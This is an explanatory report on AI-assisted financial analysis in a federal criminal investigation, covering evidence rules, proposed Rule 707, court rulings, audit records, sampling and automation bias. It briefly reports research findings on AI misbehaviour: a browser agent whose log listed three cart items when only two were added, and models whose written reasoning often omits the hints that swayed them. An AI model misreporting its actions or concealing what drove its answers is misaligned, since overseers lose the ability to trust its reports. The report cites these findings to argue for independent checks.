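It is harder to say whether the government has suppressed the page if Marín received it along with ten million others. Courts generally find that prosecutors have not suppressed something the defence already has. In the prosecution of Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, the government handed over several hundred million pages. The Fifth Circuit held in 2009 that this did not violate *Brady*, partly because the files were electronic and searchable and the government had also provided indexes and a set of important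 documents. The court did not rule out that prosecutors could violate *Brady* by burying a helpful document in a huge file.

AI changes the practical side of that argument. If HSI has a structured table of every payment and the defence has only the scans, HSI can search in a second for money going from Marín to Acme, while his lawyer might need months to do the same. Giving the defence the table would narrow the gap. It would also help prosecutors, because the defence could point out a missing loan before the trial rather than during it. But the table has the same omission as the chart, so the defence needs the scans as well.

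A payment left out of the analysis can matter even if it would not clear anyone. Under the tracing rules that courts use for mixed accounts, omitting a deposit of lawful money can make a later purchase look as if more criminal money went into it than did. The omission can also affect the sentence, because federal sentencing guidelines for fraud depend heavily on the amount of the loss. *Brady* covers evidence that bears on punishment as well as guilt.

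### From the bank to the jury

Suppose Marín's case goes to trial and prosecutors want to show the jury a chart of 40 payments, totalling $900,000, from Acme to three accounts they attribute to him. The records come from two banks and his laptop.

Prosecutors first have to authenticate the records, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the records are what the prosecutors say they are. Bank employees usually don't have to testify, because Rule 902(11) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets one of them certify in writing that the bank made the records in the ordinary course of business. The same certificate helps satisfy the hearsay rule. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that the copy of the laptop's data matches the original, typically by comparing their hashes.

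Rule 1006 allows a party to use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The records must be admissible, and the other side must get the chance to examine or copy them at a reasonable time and place. An amendment in December 2024 made explicit that the summary is itself evidence, even if nobody introduces the underlying records. A chart that goes beyond summarising the records, for example by labelling an arrow "laundered funds", may qualify only as an illustrative aid under Rule 107, which jurors can look at during testimony but normally cannot take with them when they deliberate.

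The analyst or accountant who prepared the chart then testifies. If she compared each of the 40 payments with the bank's page, she can vouch for them from her own work, and it hardly matters that AI found them first. This is probably the easiest way to use AI in a criminal case, and it resembles what Hatch's team told him about verifying transactions later. It doesn't work when her testimony depends on payments she has not checked. If she tells the jury that these were the only payments from Acme to Marín, or that they made up 80% of his income, she is relying on the software to have read everything else correctly.

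She must also connect the three accounts to Marín. If all three account-opening forms have the same passport number, she can point to it. If the connection is a matching program's estimate of 99%, the jury has no way to assess that figure, and prosecutors will probably need an expert. Rule 702 requires them to show that the expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies reliable methods to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated that they must show each of these is more likely than not. The expert may have to explain how often the program treats two different people as one, and whether anyone has tested it on records like these. An agent who tells the jury that the payments match a known laundering pattern is probably giving expert testimony too.

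In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted prosecutors' use of an expert to present the findings of an absent laboratory analyst. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), most lower courts seem to read the decision as barring the expert from relying on the absent analyst's report at all, at least if the analyst wrote it for use as evidence. If one HSI analyst decided which accounts were Marín's and then left the agency, her supervisor may not be able to testify in her place just by reading her notes. The model that suggested the matches raises a separate issue, since nobody can cross-examine it.

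Before and during this process, Marín's lawyer can demand the originals behind the chart, the expert's reasons and, after the analyst has testified, her earlier statements. The lawyer can also ask the judge for a hearing on whether the matching method is reliable, hire an expert to repeat the analysis, and question the analyst about how many pages she read. If the software first produced a different chart, the lawyer could usefully ask about that too.

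### Proposed Rule 707

Prosecutors could try to avoid the expert by having an analyst who knows nothing about the software print out its conclusion and tell the jury where it came from. Rule 702 might not apply, because the analyst is not offering her own opinion. Rule 901(b)(9) requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but that is part of the authentication test, which has a much lower standard. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026, discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authentication with reliability.

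National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) says that a party offering an AI-enhanced forensic accounting report in a civil case usually has to show only that the report is relevant and authentic. It adds that a real reliability hearing would probably force software companies to disclose error rates and training data, which many would resist.

The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish a version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. That version applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, except for the output of simple instruments such as thermometers. Of the 59 written comments the committee received by the deadline, three supported the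 rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters objected that the term "machine-generated" was far too broad.

Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee, set out a revised draft in May 2026. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead, and makes four main demands on the party offering the evidence:

- The AI output must meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony.
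- That party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced the output reliably.
- In exceptional circumstances, a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
- The other side must get reasonable notice.

Under the explanatory note attached to the draft, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They would also consider whether independent bodies had evaluated the system, and whether its tests resembled the case at hand. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can explain would usually fail, though it might still pass if an expert described its training and showed that its error rate was low. Hatch said HSI asks vendors similar questions, so a tool that met his standard would have a good chance of satisfying the rule if it ever took effect.

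The draft would apply only to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, so it would not cover everything that AI did in a case like Hatch's. A clerk who copies $48,500 from a bank statement is not giving an expert opinion, so a model that does the same would probably fall outside the rule, even if it misreads the figure. The rule would more likely cover a conclusion that three accounts belong to one man, or that a set of payments looks like laundering. In practice, copying and conclusions are hard to separate, because the conclusions depend on the copied figures. The defence could raise extraction errors under the draft's requirement for "sufficient facts or data".

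Prosecutors and defence lawyers disagree about whether courts need the rule. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Justice Department, told the committee in May that the department would prefer no Rule 707. She said judges can already require an expert when they think one is necessary, and that parties offering AI evidence without an expert had yet to become a problem. She also worried that the rule would cover many technologies that courts routinely accept. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that simply copies a phone and an AI tool that uses the copied data to "identify patterns or infer relationships". In her view, the second kind should have to meet the standard for experts. Hatch's transaction map sounds much like the second kind.

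Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported Owens on this point. She said under current law a judge could let an ordinary witness present a program's analytical conclusion without any reliability test, which she called untenable.

The rule would bind defendants too. Steptoe's *AI In The Courtroom* (2026) gives the example of a fraud defendant who offers an AI-produced accounting report to show that the data don't fit the government's theory. The law firm thought the published version of the rule could help such defendants by giving them a clear way to get these reports admitted as evidence. The cost of technical experts may cancel out that benefit, since some commenters warned that needing them would favour the richer side. In a criminal case that is usually the government, although a famous defendant with terabytes of financial records might also be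 able to afford them.

Rule 707 is not in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and agreed unanimously to study the revised draft further. According to Baker Botts, speakers at panels in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), published before the October panels, put the earliest date on which any version could take effect more than three years away. The existing rules will almost certainly apply at trial in any case HSI brings in the next few years.

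### Rulings on AI evidence and prompts

In October 2024, a New York court that handles estates issued the decision closest to financial analysis, *Matter of Weber*. An expert on damages had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculations, but he could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answers. The judge put one investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different figures. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability. The decision does not bind federal courts, but it shows the trouble a witness can face without a record of the prompts.

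In *Kohls v. Ellison* (January 2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a misinformation expert's written statement because it cited articles that did not exist. The expert had used GPT-4o while drafting it and had not caught the false citations. The judge said this destroyed his credibility with the court, even though the rest of the statement may have been sound. An analyst who presents one invented payment to a jury could lose credibility in much the same way.

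In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis in Chicago issued an opinion on the use of force during immigration operations. She wrote that body-camera video showed a DHS agent giving ChatGPT a brief description and some images and asking it to compile a report. The prompt came to light only because the camera was recording. Ellis said that using ChatGPT this way undermined the reports' credibility and might explain why they did not match the video.

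In another case, *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, agents seized documents that Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had created by using Anthropic's Claude to work through his possible defence. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither the privilege for communications with a lawyer nor the protection for work done to prepare for trial applied, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use it. The ruling does not give defendants a matching right to see what investigators typed into AI tools, because the government can still rely on Rule 16's exception for internal documents.

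Courts have also dealt with alleged deepfakes (fabricated recordings or documents that pass for real ones). Jeffrey, in *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*, describes a California judge who threw out a housing case in 2025 over what appeared to be a fake video of a witness. Such cases are still rare in federal courts. Furman reported that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. The problem could reach financial cases through forged bank statements or invoices, and an AI system would enter a forged payment in the table just as it would a real one. The obvious check is to compare the statement with the bank's own copy.

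None of these rulings decided whether a defendant can obtain a federal analyst's prompts, or whether an AI-built map of payments is reliable enough for a jury.

### Police reports written with AI

Some states have passed laws on AI in police reports without waiting for the courts to rule. A 2025 Utah law requires a police report written wholly or partly with generative AI to include a notice that it contains AI-generated content. The officer must also certify that he or she has checked the report for accuracy.

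California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. A police report written with AI must name the program and carry the officer's signature. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and any video or audio that went into it. A defence lawyer can then compare the draft with the final version to see what, if anything, the officer changed. The law also provides that the draft is not the officer's own statement, which makes it harder for a lawyer to treat a mistake in the draft as something the officer once said. The Jencks Act leaves it uncertain whether a lawyer could do that with a federal agent's AI draft.

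These laws cover state and local police, so they do not bind HSI. They also apply to written reports, and a table of a million payments may not count as one. FedScoop reported that HSI requires investigators to document their use of AI, but HSI has not published the wording, so it is unclear whether they must name the tool. Nothing public indicates that they must keep the first draft.

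## Making AI output auditable

Hatch's requests to vendors, as FedScoop reported them, were for source citations, access to the documents behind an answer, validation at every step and humans in the loop. A supplier could meet all of these on paper with a tool that prints a page number beside each answer and has a button marked "approve". To be useful in a contract, the requests have to describe something HSI can test. HSI has not published a specification, but Hatch's remarks could translate into one like this:

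| Request | What the software would have to do | How HSI could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Source citations | Attach a file, page and position to every payment | Open a random sample of citations and look for the payment |
| Access to documents | Open the original page from the result, for analysts now and for the defence later | Try it on an exported copy of the case, away from the supplier's servers |
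| Validation at each step | Save the output of each step separately, with the result of every automatic check | Plant errors at each step and count how many the checks catch |
| Humans in the loop | Keep unreviewed results out of reports, and record who reviewed what | Put known errors in the review queue and count how many people approve them |

### An audit record for one payment

Take the statement line used earlier, "03/04 WIRE OUT ACME HLDGS 48,500.00". Suppose the model misread the amount as $43,500 and an analyst corrected it. With invented details, the full record of that payment might look like this:

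| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source file | Bank statement in PDF, with the file's hash |
| Page and position | Page 14, with the coordinates of a box around the line |
| Model and settings | Exact version of the model and of the program running it, temperature 0, seed 7 |
| Prompt | Extraction prompt, version 12, stored in full |
| Raw output | 03/04; 43,500.00; J. Marin; ACME HLDGS |
| Date rule | Month first, because 03/25 appears on page 15; stored as 4 March |
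| Balance check | Failed: calculated closing balance $5,000 too high |
| Correction | Amount changed from 43,500.00 to 48,500.00 |
| Identity link | ACME HLDGS matched to Acme Holdings by the account number on the wire form |
| Reviewer and time | Analyst 0417, who opened page 14 at 10:42 on 16 November and approved the row at 10:44 |

The record keeps the wrong figure alongside the correction so that people can later count how often the model misread amounts, and a defence lawyer can find out that it misread this one. The identity link has its own entry because a different program may have made it, and someone may need to undo it without changing the amount.

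RAVEn already hashed files and logged user actions, so HSI has kept some of this information before. The entries about the model are newer. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), written for researchers, treats the model version, configuration and date as necessary for checking a study, and recommends archiving the raw outputs. HSI could store the prompt once and refer to it by number. Even at three kilobytes per payment, records for a million payments would then take up about three gigabytes, a small amount compared with terabytes of source files.

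Ordinary software should record what an AI model does, because the model's own account can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people using an AI agent that operates a web browser. One participant had it order food. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

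The software also needs to record pages where it finds no payments. An entry such as "page 15: read, no payments found" lets a reviewer distinguish such a page from one the software never opened.

### Four meanings of "auditable"

A vendor and an investigator can both use the word "auditable" and mean different things by it. For the Acme payment, it could mean any of these:

| Meaning | Question | What current models allow |
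|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Where in the records does this payment come from? | Reliable to the page if ordinary code records the page; models often mark the wrong spot |
| Repeating | Would the same run produce the same row? | Possible on a model HSI controls, with special settings; unreliable on a hosted one |
| Explaining | Why did the model return $43,500? | Not reliably; a model can write out reasons, but they may omit what influenced it |
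| Proving | Did $48,500 really go to Acme? | Not from the model; it takes the page, the balance or the other bank's record |

An output can have some of these properties and lack others. The misread payment has a valid source link, and a model with fixed settings might return $43,500 every time, so the error would pass both a tracing test and a repeat run.

How much an explanation matters depends on the task. When the software copies a figure, an analyst can catch an error by comparing the figure with the page, without knowing why the model made it. No page will show that J. Marin and Juan Marín are the same man, so a reviewer has to examine the reasons for that judgement. For this task, a matching program that shows how much each field added to the probability of a match is easier to audit than a language model that outputs only "same".

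### Whether AI citations support the claim

Models are much better at answering a question about a document than at pointing to the evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and mark the part of the page that supported the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 on its answers alone, but 59.0 when the marked region also had to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest combined score, 76.0.

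The best open-weight model scored 22.5 on the combined measure, but 72.3 on its answers alone. This is a problem for HSI because Fallah wants to run such models on local servers. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 16 models. Without special training, even the largest rarely scored above 35% at locating the evidence. Training on the benchmark's own examples raised small models' scores by more than 20 points and put them ahead of larger models without that training, so an agency could probably fix part of the problem itself.

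Both teams generated their answer keys automatically, by hiding parts of a page and measuring the effect on a model's answer, so some of the keys may be wrong. Many of the *CiteVQA* questions also required combining evidence from several places, which is harder than copying one payment. Newer models may do better. But a developer doesn't need to rely on the model for the location. The program can record which page it sent, search that page's text for "48,500.00", and flag the row if the figure isn't there.

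Simple text matching can also repair citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of finding the passage that supports a claim in a research paper. A standard word-matching program did as well as the best open model tested. Word matching can't tell whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, so a second check has to follow.

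Citations are less reliable in reports that a model composes from many sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. An analyst who checked only that a link led to a page on the right subject would often have missed that the page didn't support the claim.

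Allowing AI models to do more research made their citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages. Summarizing a large financial case would also require a model to combine many passages.

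Other tests have produced much better figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. The tests used different questions and models, but they also checked citations differently, which alone can change the result greatly. When Goo and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on identical AI answers, the share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Most of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. In a separate test against human labels, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the claims that people had judged supported. A vendor's statement that "97% of citations are verified" therefore means little unless the vendor also names the checker and gives its error rate.

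Goo and colleagues also describe a way to get a guarantee from an imperfect checker. Suppose HSI has 99 citations that analysts have found to be unsupported, and wants to catch at least 90% of such errors in future:

1. The checker gives each of the 99 bad citations a score for how well the source seems to support it.
2. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold.
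3. It then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

A new bad citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked by score with the 99 old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the 90th-lowest old score. A poor checker still meets the target but flags more good citations. The guarantee holds only if new errors resemble the old ones, so a threshold set on printed bank statements could fail on handwritten ledgers.

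*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) supports Hatch's insistence on validating every step. The paper examines three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another, and traces each mistake to the agent that introduced it. When an agent quoted or summarised a single document, 0.9% to 14.9% of its sentences contained an error or a citation fault. In other steps, the rate was 16.8% to 92.5%. Within one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, it rose from 3.8% for passages quoted from one document to 62% for summaries of everything a search returned.

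A model did the grading and agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for grading errors to explain. Extracting payments one page at a time closely resembles the steps with the fewest errors, while writing an account of the whole case resembles the steps with more. Hirsch and colleagues improved the share of properly cited claims by 5% when they told the lead agent not to use uncited information and gave it the original passages instead of another agent's notes.

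### Getting the same answer twice

A language model builds its answer from small pieces of text, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable piece, so the same page and prompt should give the same answer, but on hosted services they often don't.

The output varies because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6 in one order and 0.6000000000000001 in another. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab as concluding that changing server load was the main cause of the variation. The differences are tiny, but if a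 smudged digit is almost equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, they can determine which one goes in the table.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a "seed", a number that fixes the random choices, does not guarantee identical output, because the probabilities behind those choices can still change with the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch made no difference. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an open model called Qwen3-8B then gave exactly the same output in 1,000 runs, but did about 61.5% less work in a given time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running models. HSI could accept such a slowdown for the records in a case heading for trial.

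*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier research showing that results vary more as the generated text gets longer. This is another reason, besides the missing rows in long tables, to process one page at a time.

None of this works if the model changes, so a copy on HSI's own servers is safer than a hosted model. The *Guidelines* warn that even a local model can give different outputs under identical settings. An agency that wants to repeat a run years later has to keep the model file and its hash, the program that ran it, the settings, and preferably the same type of hardware. With a hosted model, the saved raw output may be all that remains, but it still shows what the model returned on the day, which is often what a court will ask.

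Extraction by code is easier to repeat because the unpredictable part happens only once, when the model writes the program. After that, HSI only has to keep the program. But if the program has a mistake, it will repeat that mistake every time it runs.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. HSI should save this text but not treat it as an explanation for the result.

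Researchers test such reasoning by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and an honest account would mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Earlier research had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages depend partly on how the reasoning is graded. Three grading methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

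Models acknowledged hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user in only 53.9% of cases, a lower rate than for most other hints. An analyst who types "Marin controls Acme, find the payments that prove it" has given the model such a hint. The model may match J. Marin to Juan Marín because the prompt implied it, then give a shared address as the reason. Reading that reason would not reveal the prompt's influence, but running the match again with a neutral prompt might, so the audit record needs to include the original prompt.

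Young also found, by counting keywords, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. A system that stores only the answer would lose much of the evidence of what influenced the model.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models may go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. So this reasoning may be more informative when a model follows money through six accounts than when it compares two names. Even so, an agency that has to defend the six-account trace in court would be better off having ordinary code calculate it.

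### Checking a random sample by hand

No one can compare a million rows with the original pages, but a random sample can put a limit on the error rate. Suppose an analyst checks 300 random rows and finds no errors. If 1% of all rows were wrong, each row in the sample would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 were right would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

An error rate of 1% or more would therefore have produced at least one error in the sample about 95% of the time, so the analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A database of a million rows could still contain almost 10,000 bad ones. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, which puts the upper limit after a clean sample of n rows at about 3 divided by n.

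| Rows checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Bad rows still possible in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Lowering the limit on the error rate tenfold requires checking ten times as many rows. One error among the 300 rows would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 16,000 rows. A database like the one in the earlier example, with 99.5% of fields right and about 2% of rows wrong, would have about six wrong rows on average in a sample of 300. A sample that size is therefore enough to expose a poor extraction, though far too small to certify an excellent one.

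The sample is also a poor check on small groups of records. If one bank supplied only 200 of the million rows, there is a 94% chance that none of them will be among the 300. The software could then have got all of that bank's dates wrong without affecting the result. Analysts should therefore sample each bank and document type separately, and check more of the records that matter most to the case. They should also check every payment that prosecutors plan to show a jury, however few errors the sample contains.

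### Finding what the software missed

Checking the payments on a map finds false entries but not missing ones, as with Marín's loan. Checking a random sample of rows can't find missing payments either, because they have no rows.

Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts millions of emails for a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. They draw a random sample from the irrelevant pile and read it, which they call an elusion test. Investigators could do this with the pages on which the software found no payments.

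Suppose the software found payments on 36,000 pages and set aside two million others. An analyst reads 1,500 of the discarded pages and finds payments on three:

- Share of discarded pages with payments = 3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%
- Estimated pages missed = 0.2% × 2,000,000 = 4,000
- Share of all payment pages missed = 4,000 ÷ (36,000 + 4,000) = 10%

A vendor could truthfully say that the software was right about 99.8% of the pages it discarded, even though it missed a tenth of the pages that mattered. The estimate is rough because it is based on only three hits, and the true number of missed pages could be as high as about 10,000.

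An elusion test doesn't cover payments the software skipped on a page it did read. To find those, an analyst can pick pages at random, count every payment on each, and compare the count with the database. For bank statements, the balance check does much of this automatically. Similarly, in identity resolution, reviewing the matches a program made will turn up false merges, but finding false splits requires sampling the pairs it rejected.

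### How well people check AI output

All of this arithmetic assumes that the person checking a wrong row notices the mistake, but people often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. An analyst who approves the $43,500 figure makes an error of commission, while one who never looks for the skipped loan makes an error of omission.

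The experiment closest to checking bank records used company emissions reports. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people recruited online ten tables each and asked whether the figure given with each table was right. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but had chosen them themselves, planting errors of the kinds that real models had made. People caught 82% of the altered or misspelled numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the rules printed on the screen, such as a figure that did not cover the whole company.

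Those catch rates make a clean sample weaker evidence of accuracy. If a checker notices 77% of errors, finding no mistakes in 300 rows means the true error rate is below about 1.3%, rather than 1%. If the checker notices 31%, the limit is about 3.2%, or 32,000 bad rows in a million. With errors of this last kind, an analyst might approve a figure from an original table despite a note elsewhere that a later table replaces it.

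Beck and colleagues also tried to improve the checking. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, although it was only 75 pence. Requiring people to type the right figure whenever they rejected one made them reject fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The participants were not financial analysts. There was also no comparison group working without AI suggestions, so the experiment measures how well people check rather than how much the AI label misled them.

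Two medical experiments measured how much wrong advice misleads people by comparing doctors' performance with wrong and with correct suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of them, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

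Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have built up trust, though Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they varied the accuracy of their first three suggestions. Hatch may be right that AI makes a good agent faster, but a good agent can still approve a wrong answer.

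### What helps reviewers find errors

Sources that people can check may help them catch an AI's errors better than explanations do. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong, while checkable sources reduced their reliance on the wrong ones. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. For a payment, a picture of the statement line beside the extracted figures would probably help an investigator more than a paragraph on how the model read it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study in which highlighted source text saved legal experts editing time and raised their trust in the output, though the added trust is useful only if the output is reliable.

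Long logs of the AI's actions don't seem to help much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies, with 12 people in each. In the first, people and the agent together got the cost of annual aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, despite a detailed log of each step. In the second, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. For the third, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they missed. A tidy audit trail could reassure a reviewer at HSI in the same way.

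According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. In a financial case, the software could show an analyst the statement line and ask for the amount and payee before revealing what the model had read. This is slower than clicking "approve", so it makes most sense for the random samples and for payments that will be used in court.

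Warnings can direct attention to doubtful results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in half the cases. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three different models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two aids together, so it is unclear which helped.

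A second model is a weaker safeguard when it replaces the human check. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes asking models to find errors planted in AI-generated work, including code and analysis. Even when pooled, the models' reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. HSI could learn more from testing its own analysts this way than from a record of their approvals. A supervisor could slip known errors, such as a changed payee or a deleted payment, into the review queue and measure how many the analysts mark as correct.

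## Federal rules for high-impact AI

A White House policy requires federal agencies to test their AI, train the people who use it and monitor the results, but only for uses the agency classifies as high-impact. HSI has decided that some of its planned tools are not high-impact, and its reasons would also apply to much of the financial analysis Hatch described.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out the policy. Officials usually call this memorandum M-25-21. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, signed it on 3 April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum that had similar safeguards.

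### The definition and the presumption

AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil liberties, privacy, health, safety, and access to jobs or credit. Arrests and home searches have such effects, so for HSI the classification usually depends on whether the AI's output was a principal basis for the decision.

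The memorandum doesn't explain the phrase "a principal basis," but the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, written in early 2025 about the same phrase in the Biden memorandum, argues that the AI's output need only be an important factor, not the main reason.

M-25-21 also lists purposes for which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact. The law enforcement purposes include identifying criminal suspects, producing risk assessments of individuals, matching faces or fingerprints, monitoring social media and applying digital forensic techniques. The list does not mention financial analysis. Its wording is also rather circular, because it covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether the AI does so is usually the point in dispute.

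To set the presumption aside, an official must explain in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary where the law allows, but OMB receives the full explanation only if it asks. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time. According to a footnote, AI can play a part in a listed activity without being a principal basis for the result. However, M-25-21 allows a high-impact finding whether or not a person oversees the decision.

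M-25-21 does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. A balance check or a search for cash deposits within five days would therefore fall outside it, even if an arrest depended on the result. The policy does not address programs that a language model wrote and that then run without the model.

### What agencies must do

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices:

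- Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real use. If the agency cannot see inside a vendor's model, it must send the model test questions or have the vendor run the agency's test data.
- Write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, and its expected benefit compared with the existing process. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
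- Monitor the AI for harm and for changes in performance.
- Train and assess the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

The testing and impact assessment requirements would matter most for a tool like the one Hatch's team used. HSI would have had to test it on data similar to real bank records and compare its expected benefit with that of the manual process. A qualitative comparison would satisfy the memorandum, but even that might have supported the three-month estimate better than one employee's recollection.

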